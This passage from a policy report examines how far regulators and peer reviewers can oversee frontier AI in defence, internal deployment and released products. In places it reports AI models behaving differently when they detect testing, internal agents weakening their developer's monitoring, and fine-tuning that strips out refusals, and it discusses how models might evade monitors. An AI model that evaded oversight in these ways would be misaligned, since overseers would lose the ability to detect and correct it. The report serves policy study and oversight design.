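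Which reform helps more also depends on the weights. With the original weights, better reporting that raised the visible part of internal deployment from 0.30 to 0.80 would add about 12 points to the reachable share, while extending the regulator's authority to half of defence risk would add only about 3. With the defence-heavy weights, the reporting reform would add 7 points and the extra authority 9. That 9-point gain depends on the regulator seeing half of what happens in the defence programmes it has authority over, which is optimistic for classified work.

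The reachable share depends on authority multiplied by visibility, so neither is worth much without the other. For example, a court might decide that a law covers far less internal use than its supporters believed, cutting the covered share from 0.70 to 0.20. The legally excluded share would rise by 17.5 points, but the reachable share would fall by only about 5 points, because the regulator wasn't seeing most of that activity anyway.

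The weights are the least reliable inputs, since rare disasters can dominate them. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, while a 1-in-10,000 chance amounts to 100. Nobody can currently tell which probability is closer to the truth for frontier AI, and a tenfold error in one probability could reorder the whole table.

Visibility is also easy to overstate. A regulator that hears of three out of ten internal incidents might put v at 0.30, but if one of the other seven carried 90% of the potential harm, v is at most 0.10. This can happen even when developers hide nothing, because the incident most likely to go unreported is one that the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't understand.

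Two simplifications make the 46% estimate too optimistic. It assumes that reviewers see everything the regulator sees, but in practice they read a sample of its files. If they saw only half of what matters, the figure would fall to 23%. The estimate also covers only one country, which has a working regulator and agrees to a review. If two countries each accounted for half the world's risk and one refused a review, the worldwide figure would again be 23%.

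### Whether private firms still lead

Real figures can narrow the range of weights a little. In 2023 Trager and colleagues prioritised civilian AI partly because they thought private firms led development, so serious risks would appear there first. They cited 2022 investment of about $47 billion by US firms and $3 billion by the federal government, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. For 2026 alone, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, though some of the money pays for things other than AI.

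The American government has also tried to spend much more. In April 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, requested $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in the 2027 fiscal year in its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The document says the department buys chips piecemeal, in clusters that don't connect, and proposes a shared system built on government-owned infrastructure. The money would pay for regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, portable computing units in containers, and some facilities that contractors would own and run.

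The plan includes a "strategic training core". A large computing centre would remove one of the main obstacles the military would face in training its own frontier model. But the plan doesn't say what the core would train, and it might mostly tune models that companies had already built.

If the government got all of the $46 billion requested, the four companies' planned spending would still be about 16 times as large, almost the same ratio as in 2022. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the figures cover different years and different kinds of spending. But the request is nearly as much as all US firms invested in AI in 2022, and close to the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that spent this much could plausibly become a frontier developer. That was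 not a realistic prospect with the $3 billion budget.

Congress seems unlikely to provide the money soon. The request is part of a $350 billion package that needs a special budget procedure, and Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, reported on 12 November that the package's biggest obstacles had come from the president's own party. House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had not voted on their plan before the midterm elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on 23 November that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee thought Congress was out of time to pass such a package.

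Some of the package could still pass through the regular defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion there, about a fifth of the package, including $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for fighter aircraft. AI infrastructure would have to compete with munitions and ships for any money added later.

The request also shows why "government AI spending" is hard to define. The same section of the budget request includes $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects in areas such as cyber operations and intelligence reporting. The AI total is about $49 billion without the drone money and $102.5 billion with it, although a cheap attack drone may not use a frontier model. Details of the deterrence money are classified. Part of the infrastructure money would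 go to contractors, so the same dollars could appear as government spending in one table and as company revenue in another.

#### Who owns the chips

Measuring chip ownership avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate doesn't capture every owner and might miss a secret government cluster. But chips at frontier scale need power stations, buildings and suppliers, so a government would struggle to hide enough of them to overturn the ranking.

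Commercial data centres can run classified work for governments, and figures on chip ownership don't separate that work from ordinary business. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, much of the world's AI computing also goes to users other than the top AI companies.

#### Where private development leaves the risk

The Pentagon's behaviour is good evidence that private firms still lead. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the military depends on commercial AI after decades of handing its technology needs to private companies. In October, they wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, although officials had said in September that most classified work had already moved off them. If the best-funded military in the world could build an equivalent itself,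 it would have had strong reason to do so during its dispute with Anthropic.

The 2023 premise is still right that private companies develop the leading models, but it no longer follows that serious risks will appear first in civilian use. An army can start using a company's model soon after the company finishes it, and may use it for things no civilian customer would be allowed to do. Maven reportedly ran Claude on the first day of the war with Iran. Even an army without a contract isn't far behind, since it can use open-weight models. *The Epoch Brief* puts the best of these about four months behind the best closed models.

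Spending is a particularly poor guide to military risk, because a military can use a model after its developer has already paid for the expensive part, which is training. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The whole agreement comes to about 3% of that year's bill. A review that weighted defence by spending would conclude that military use barely mattered, even though the model was reportedly part of a system that helped to choose targets.

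All these figures are mainly about the United States, which publishes a detailed defence budget, so they are not a good basis for setting a weight for China. Chinese army offices have been trying to buy DeepSeek's models, which suggests that companies build the military's models there too, but there is little evidence of how much those offices spend or what they use the models for.

### Computing for research and for customers

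The closest thing to a public measure of internal deployment is how developers divide their computing between serving customers and doing research and training.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so an even split would mean that about $8 billion paid for work customers never saw directly. Most of Anthropic's computing bill that year went to research and training, and the equivalent figure there would be at least $3.4 billion.

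These sums are growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its research computing grew even as research's share of the total shrank. If that share fell from two-thirds to a half while the total quadrupled, research computing tripled. A regulator who tracked only research's share would think internal use was becoming less important.

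The fact that half of computing is internal doesn't show that half of the risk is, because most research computing isn't internal deployment. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. An experiment that trains a small model and then deletes it poses little danger, while an agent that edits the company's safety monitoring code might be far more dangerous and use only a tiny fraction of the computing.

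It is also unclear which category such an agent belongs in. When an engineer asks an internal model to write code, the company is running a finished model, much as it does for a customer, but for its own research. A developer could count that as either kind of computing. The estimates also don't include how much work internal agents do or what access they have while doing it, which would be useful for deciding how much weight to give internal deployment.

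Epoch AI's figures also have wide margins of error. Its estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, the top of the range is about two and a half times the bottom. Part of the estimate for Anthropic rests on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. These estimates are precise enough to show that research takes a large share of developers' computing, but not to distinguish a weight of 0.35 from one of 0.20.

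### How far internal models are ahead

Internal deployment matters more if a company's internal models are better than its public ones. Otherwise a regulator could learn most of what it needed from the public models.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. The announcement may not be the day that customers get access.

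How much a six-week delay before public release matters depends on how often new models come out. Suppose a developer releases a better model every six months and starts using each one internally six weeks before release. Its staff then have a better model than the public for 6 of every 26 weeks, or 23% of the time. If it releases one every three months, the same six weeks make up 46% of the time. Once the delay is as long as the gap between releases, the public never has the developer's best model. Faster releases can therefore make internal deployment more important even if companies don't hold their models back for longer.

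A single case can't establish a typical delay, and more cases would only partly solve the problem. The delay can be measured only for models that companies eventually release, so any average leaves out models that stay inside the company permanently, and those might well have the riskiest abilities. A long delay can also be a good sign, because some of that time goes on safety testing. A developer that rushed a model out in three days would score much better on this measure than a careful one.

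#### Results from unreleased models

Published results give more direct evidence of a lead. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

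OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). So the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. The single prompts make it less likely that the results came from months of expert coaching. Customers with public models could have tried the same problems, and many were still open.

An internal OpenAI model has since disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

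These papers are strong evidence that OpenAI had an internal model that was better at mathematics than the models it was selling, but weaker evidence of how much better. Measuring the gap would require running a public model on the same 4,000 problems with the same prompts and the same amount of computing. The internal model would be only slightly ahead if the public model made progress on 8% of the problems, but far ahead if the public model made progress on 1%.

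Skill in mathematics doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, and a model that proves theorems may be no better at deceiving its developer. But mathematics has at least one dangerous use, breaking encryption, and VandeHei reported that officials kept the developers' fast progress on it secret for months. The October papers covered results that OpenAI was happy to advertise. A company would have good reasons not to publish an equally large advance in hacking or biology, so public results probably understate how far ahead internal models are in the areas that matter most for safety.

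A regulator can't assume that the public model is a good substitute for the one inside the company, which is a reason not to give internal deployment a very small weight in the estimate. This doesn't justify any particular weight, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that even a much better model does limited harm if a few hundred trained employees use it behind good safeguards.

### Where the estimate breaks down

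The formula treats the sources of risk as separate, but one model can contribute to all of them. A company's engineers might use a model to write code while customers chat with the same model and a fine-tuned copy runs on a classified network. Grouping models by source of risk would count that model several times.

Sorting harmful events by where they would happen works better. If the same flaw could cause a leak from a public chatbot and a bad recommendation in a military headquarters, those are two events, each in its own group. This avoids double counting, but the formula does not account for the events' common cause.

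Reviewers may be able to catch some defence risk indirectly, because the military and public versions of a system can share flaws. Suppose a quarter of the defence risk comes from shared flaws, and the civilian regulator would find 80% of those by testing the public version. That would add about 3 percentage points to the reachable share with the original weights, and about 8 with the defence-heavy ones. This assumes that someone passes the finding to the army and that the army acts on it. The collision near Washington makes that hard to take for granted, because the Army had never asked for the civil regulator's data.

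If an AI agent used inside a developer quietly weakens a quality check on training data, the damage may first appear months later in a released product. The formula counts that event under released products, where it puts 76% of the risk within a review's reach, even though the mistake happened where the regulator sees little. A reviewer could find that the regulator handled the product failure well and never learn how it began.

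#### Why counting incidents would mislead

Replacing guessed weights with counts of disclosed incidents could mislead, because an incident is disclosed only if somebody notices it and then chooses, or has, to reveal it, and the chance of that differs greatly from one setting to another. Several of the incidents that AI companies described in 2026 arose in testing or internal use, so a simple count would make internal deployment look like a large part of the problem and military use look almost harmless.

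Suppose released AI products, AI used inside developers, and defence and intelligence programmes each caused 100 incidents in a year, and outsiders learned of 20, 10 and 1 of them respectively. They would conclude that released products cause 65% of incidents, internal deployment 32% and defence and intelligence 3%, when each actually caused a third. Correcting the count requires knowing what share of each source's incidents was disclosed, and nobody can calculate that without knowing how many went undisclosed.

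Disclosure rates also change, so if a new law made companies report more, internal incidents would appear to rise even if the models were behaving better. Most of the published cases did little harm, so they are better evidence of how often things go wrong than of how bad the harm could get. Still, one confirmed case is enough to prove that a particular kind of failure can happen, and it may show which safeguard failed.

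#### Risk that someone else manages

Risks outside a review's reach may still be managed. Developers employ safety staff and monitor their own agents. The Pentagon has testers, lawyers and an inspector general, and congressional committees can see classified files. If these safeguards all worked well, the 54% outside the review's reach in the example could contain less actual danger than the 46% within it, because a regulator might see that a product is dangerous and do nothing.

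It is hard to judge how well they work, partly for the same reasons that keep reviewers out. A former American military official told Vincent that without transparency there was a real risk of the military misusing or misapplying AI. That is one anonymous opinion, but the official had worked inside the system and was worried about security rather than about satisfying foreigners.

A peer review exists partly to reassure other governments, and those governments care who manages a risk. If the Pentagon's inspector general finds a flaw in a targeting system and the programme fixes it, soldiers and civilians are safer, but a foreign government that never hears about the flaw or the repair has no more reason for confidence than before.

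## Ways to bring the missing areas under review

Five changes could let outside reviewers examine more of this activity. Some require only the statute and a willing official, while others require people with security clearance or new reports from companies.

| Remedy | Gap it narrows | Access it needs | Who would object | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the exemptions | Legal exclusion, by exposing it | Laws, yearly totals, interviews with domestic overseers | Defence and intelligence agencies | How exempt systems behave |
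| Create defence AI regulators that allies review | Legal exclusion | Security clearance and rules for sharing secrets | Commanders and ministries | Rival states' programmes |
| Test commercial models before military tuning | Secrecy about military models | The model as its developer supplies it | Officials who want models faster | Changes after delivery |
| Require fuller reports on internal use | Visibility gap | Developers' logs, tests and staff | Developers | Whatever a developer misses or hides |
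| Publish national computing accounts | Legal exclusion and visibility gap | Chip counts and records of use | States with secret projects, cloud companies | Dangerous uses that need few chips |

### Grading the exemptions

Reviewers who can't examine exempt systems can still ask about the exemption itself, since most of the answers contain nothing secret. They could ask which activities it covers, who may invoke it and how often they do, and whether a domestic body with security clearance checks those decisions.

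Intelligence oversight already produces figures of this kind. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates each year how many foreigners the agencies targeted under their main foreign surveillance law. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports how many warrants his judges considered and how many they refused. Neither names the targets. A defence ministry could similarly report how many AI systems it had exempted, how many of those used a frontier model, and how many had since moved to civilian use. The last figure would be especially useful in the EU, where nobody has to tell the regulator when a system moves to civilian use.

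Reviewers would need to interpret the totals. If a ministry exempted 400 systems and its overseer objected to none, the ministry may have judged every case well, or the overseer may have had two staff and no right to open the files. A sensible grade would therefore depend mostly on the overseer's powers. A country where each agency decides its own exemptions and keeps no count of them would get the lowest grade, and one where outsiders with security clearance can open any file and publish totals would get the highest.

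A single annual total of exempt systems is unlikely to help a large state's enemies, though agencies would probably object that it would. A small state with three exempt systems has a better case for withholding its total, but it could report a range, such as "fewer than ten".

#### The danger of false reassurance

A more serious objection is that a good grade for civilian regulation would mislead people into thinking a country had all its AI under control. Something similar happened in public health. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness. President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020, and both countries then had very high death tolls from COVID-19. The index measured what countries had in place rather than how well their leaders would use it. It had also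 warned that no country was fully prepared, but the warning got much less attention than the ranking.

The objection is a good reason to change how reviewers publish their findings. When a company withholds important records, financial auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, so the missing evidence affects the headline result. AI reviewers could do the same by giving no overall grade and printing "defence: not assessed" as prominently as the civilian grades. If certification carried trade benefits, as Trager and colleagues propose, the certificate should be labelled as covering only civilian AI.

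The risk of false reassurance is worth accepting if the civilian review states its limits where a hurried reader will see them. Politicians would still quote the favourable findings. But cancelling the review would leave civilian regulation unexamined too, and in the collision near Washington the civil regulator made the worst mistakes.

### Safety regulators for defence AI

Because grading an exemption doesn't make the exempt systems safer, a defence ministry could set up its own AI safety regulator, separate from the people who buy and use those systems, and let regulators from allied countries review it.

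Britain set up a safety regulator for military aircraft after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Ministry of Defence created the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. It now belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the ministry but outside the chain of command that flies the aircraft.

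The same authority includes a defence nuclear regulator, which covers work that civil nuclear law exempts, such as running submarine reactors. The civil regulator licenses some of the same sites, including the Devonport dockyard, and the two sometimes inspect together. An AI regulator for defence could cooperate with its civilian counterpart in the same way when the armed forces and civilians use the same company's model. One weakness of the British example is that the ministry stopped releasing the defence nuclear regulator's annual reports in the late 2010s, on national security grounds, after releasing them for about a decade.

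In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, outside the Energy Department, to oversee safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. The board's engineers have security clearance, and some work permanently at the largest sites. The board can publish recommendations that the energy secretary must formally accept or reject, but it can't shut a plant. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and sites, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year. A defence AI regulator would need a similar legal right of access from the start, because a minister can withdraw access that depends on goodwill.

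With those rights, a regulator could have obtained Maven's logs after the Minab strike and checked whether the software displayed the age of its images. The invented numbers from the earlier estimate of a review's reach can illustrate the possible gain. Suppose the new regulator had authority over 80% of defence risk and could see 60% of that. Cleared allied reviewers could then reach about 7% of all frontier AI risk through it, up from 0.4%. With the defence-heavy weights, the share would rise from 1% to 19%.

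#### Whether allies would review each other

Military aviation regulators already review each other. European defence ministries share a procedure, also used by Australia, for deciding whether to accept another country's airworthiness certificates. The authority considering the certificates sends the authority that issued them a standard set of questions, and may also visit. Governments accept this partly because it saves them from repeating each other's inspections on aircraft they both fly. NATO members that use similar targeting software would have a comparable reason to cooperate.

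The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council brings together the bodies that oversee intelligence agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Since 2016 they have met to compare methods and discuss common problems. Their meetings show that overseers of very secretive organisations can talk regularly, which is useful for agreeing on standards. Despite its name, the council falls well short of peer review, because its members don't inspect one another or one another's agencies.

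From 2015, oversight bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's intelligence services exchanged data about suspected foreign fighters. They then compared their methods and conclusions without discussing the classified details. In a joint statement in 2018, they complained that oversight was confined to each country even though the services exchanged data across borders.

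#### The objection that a defence review leaks secrets

Defence ministries will argue that any outside review creates another way for secrets to leak, and there is precedent for their concern. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team that worked on the wartime atomic bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union.

But the European exercise shows that overseers can compare their work without exchanging files. For AI, allies could agree on a set of questions, such as whether targeting software warns its users about old images, and let each national regulator investigate at home. The regulators would exchange only their answers and the dates of any repairs. A "no" could reveal a weakness, so a regulator might wait until its ministry had fixed the problem before sharing the answer.

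Closer allies could go further. Britain and the United States have shared information about nuclear weapons design under a 1958 treaty, so a complete refusal to discuss AI testing would reflect their judgement of the review's value as well as a concern for secrecy. Secrecy is a much stronger objection to review by rivals. China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's officials question their military testers, and the allied model would not change that.

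### What the summits and the declaration have achieved

Governments already have two forums where they could discuss such reviews, though neither has led to one. One is the series of Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), comes closest to inviting a peer review. It calls on states to share information about their oversight arrangements and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, and suggests exploring visits to "facilities or centres of excellence". It also recommends that states keep audit trails, report incidents and name an official to coordinate responsible use domestically. The international steps are voluntary and apply only where consistent with national security, so a government could endorse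 the document without ever answering questions about its own systems.

Support has also fallen. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China, and neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 states attending signed at the summit. By the middle of the year, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea.

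The third document also left out three of the five main recommendations from an expert commission that the REAIM process had set up: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The forum would have been the natural place to organise reviews. In February, RSIS found no sign that anyone had agreed to host a fourth summit.

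The United States had earlier organised its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it announced in February 2023. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reports that 45 countries had joined by that November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number at 54 when the first plenary met in March 2024. The State Department listed 58 by late 2024, and no higher official count appears to have followed. China has not joined the declaration.

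The declaration has ten measures, and the plenary planned three working groups to help implement them. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) calls it a blueprint for a growing consensus but notes that it is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework. There is little public evidence that it has changed how any army tests a frontier model.

American and Chinese interest in REAIM has weakened. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that both countries sent substantially smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, and raises the question of whether middle powers will carry the work on without them. A few of the 45 endorsers could exchange answers about their oversight arrangements and publish the results, as the document they endorsed already invites them to do. This would test the method and might shame a few ministries into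 naming a responsible official, but it would leave out the United States and China, which have the most advanced models.

### Testing commercial models before military tuning

A civilian AI safety institute can test a commercial model without entering a military network, because the developer can supply the same version to the institute and the army. American law is moving towards more testing before deployment. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified networks.

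These tests need less access than any inspection of a working military system. Reviewers could ask the institute what it tested, and ask the ministry whether it bought that version. They could check the ministry's answer without seeing the model. The institute would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the ministry would calculate the fingerprint of its own copy. If the two matched, the institute's results would apply to the ministry's weights. A mismatch would mean the weights had been changed, though converting the model to run on different chips would be enough to cause one.

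Officials who want models quickly would object most. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by CNAS, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means a model pursues the goals its operators intend.

#### Why the result weakens after delivery

Even if nobody changes a model after testing, a clean test doesn't rule out dangerous answers in use. Suppose testers ask it 3,000 questions and see no dangerous answers. A standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. An army that asks 50,000 similar questions a day could still get up to about 50 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the army's questions resemble the test questions, that the army uses the same model, and that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

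The last assumption is doubtful. In some tests for misaligned behaviour in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often.

Tuning can then remove safeguards that worked in the original model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke down many of its refusals. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safeguards somewhat. A ministry may have to weaken safeguards deliberately. CNAS points out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. The model must do these things only when authorised,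 which is much harder to train and test.

The tools connected to a model change the consequences of its mistakes. If a chatbot recommends the wrong building, the error is confined to its answer, but the same model connected to a targeting system may add the building to a target list. The data given to the model also matter, because testing the model alone would not reveal that the army had given it an old map.

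The ministry could fix part of this by repeating the institute's questions on the tuned copy and reporting only whether the failure rate had risen by more than an agreed margin. That would reveal little about its secret training documents. CNAS also recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A team of testers gets the abilities the model would have, such as sending email or editing code, and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. Because the results depend less on the model's intentions, they should hold up better after tuning than results from testing its answers. The team would need to repeat the exercise whenever someone connected a new tool.

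*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that frontier models in defence must meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems, and that developers have replaced those thresholds with vaguer standards of their own. The argument is persuasive for a model that controls a weapon. It would be hard to choose a threshold for a model that summarises intelligence reports, because engineers have decades of failure data for aircraft parts but very little for such summaries.

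### The Senate bills on military AI

Congress could require suppliers to keep the Pentagon informed after it has bought a model. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. The proposal would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

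The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

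The bill would improve oversight of AI used inside developers as much as AI used inside the Pentagon. OpenAI's October cases, in which agents weakened the company's own monitoring, seem like behaviour that a supplier would have to report under the bill, but California's law might not require it. The Pentagon could therefore know more about a company's internal models than the civilian regulator does. Foreign reviewers would gain little unless the Pentagon shared the reports with them.

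The bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, suggests a different priority. Banks has been especially worried about spies, and in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he cites concerns about Chinese nationals who work for AI developers. A company might satisfy rules aimed at spies by describing its staff vetting in detail and its agents' behaviour only briefly.

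Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would do more about the Pentagon's own use of AI. It would require a senior official to approve "high-consequence" applications in writing before troops use them. The category explicitly includes software that recommends targets, so it would cover much of what the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to complete realistic tests and a legal review, and ensure the system kept logs good enough for investigators. Congress's armed services committees would normally get 15 days' notice of a new category of use, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

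That bill would also require incident reports from any company that supplies a frontier model, with no $100 million minimum. The reports would go to several Pentagon offices, the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, and the defence secretary could add other federal agencies. The civilian testing centre isn't on the list, but a small amendment could add it. Its testers could then check whether the public version of a model had the reported flaw.

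Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers attach their contents to another law. If the next Congress took them up, defence officials would probably object to the notice period, and companies would probably object to reporting faults before they understood them. Even if passed in full, the bills would leave Congress and the Pentagon to judge what went wrong, but a peer reviewer could at least ask how many approvals and incident reports there had been.

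### Fuller reports on internal use

Laws in the EU, California and New York already require developers to provide some information about internal models, but let them decide most of what their reports contain. Two proposals from 2026 describe what a good report should include.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which Delaney and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that each developer write a safety case for its riskiest internal system. The safety case would cover means, motive and opportunity separately for a model that misbehaves on its own and for an employee who steals or misuses one.

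Evidence about a misbehaving model's means includes how well it hacks and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about its motive includes what it does when it seems to be unobserved. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on who is watching. A company might argue that its coding agent is safe because it isn't skilled enough to evade the monitors. Delaney and colleagues warn that such arguments, which rest on a lack of means, are the most likely to fail over time, because models improve. They also want companies to set out the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

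An internal system is in scope if it poses more risk than anything the developer has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change undermines the existing safety case, the company has 14 days to send the regulator a new one. Otherwise it reports every three months, which should catch small changes that add up. The 14-day deadline is a weakness if the period begins when staff start using the model, because a fast agent could do a great deal of work before the regulator read anything.

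Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, start from the work that a model does. They would cover any model that performs "privileged" tasks, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. This is the better test for an ordinary released model that has unusual access inside the company. Developers would report on capabilities, use, safeguards and internal rules every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The paper picks out four questions as the most useful for the least trouble:

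- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most valuable for a regulator because the answer is a number the regulator can track over time. If the share of work reviewed by a person fell from 80% to 20% in a year, the regulator would know that AI was doing much more of the work unsupervised. Companies could still inflate the figure by counting approvals from engineers who hadn't read the work, so the second half of the question matters too.

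#### What disclosure could damage

Developers have some good reasons to resist disclosure. Details of how they use models in training could help competitors, and a description of their monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Publishing figures that show a large shift of computing power towards internal research might also push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Delaney and colleagues suggest putting material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex.

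Even with confidentiality, a company that must report what it finds may look less hard for problems. It may also point to a competitor with weaker safeguards and argue that its own are good enough. Regulators could reduce the first risk by asking how much testing a company did as well as what it found, and by looking more closely when a report lists no problems.

Charnock and colleagues admit that the reports are also hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic when the facts stay inside the company and California's maximum penalty is $1 million. The Nimrod had a safety case too, but it was of little use because nobody had checked it properly.

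Giving outsiders access is the best answer so far. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. These arrangements were voluntary, but they show that companies can let outsiders in without publishing their secrets. A law could require such a check of each safety case.

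Peer reviewers could choose an incident that a developer has made public, then ask the regulator whether an earlier report had described the system involved and, if so, what staff did about it. They would not need to read the confidential reports. Both proposals might still miss cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which came from a released model that may have had no privileged task.

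### National accounts of computing

None of these reports would reveal a frontier project that a state had kept secret from its own regulator. Such a project would need a great many chips, so states could declare their total AI computing capacity and account for how they use it. The arithmetic is simple:

unexplained remainder = total capacity − all declared uses

Suppose a country has the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. It declares that 4.5 million serve customers, 2.5 million do AI research and training, 1.5 million do other business computing, 0.3 million work for defence and intelligence, and 0.7 million are idle or under repair. These add up to 9.5 million, so it still has to explain the other 500,000. Because a data centre can switch tasks within hours, a real account would add up chip-hours over several months.

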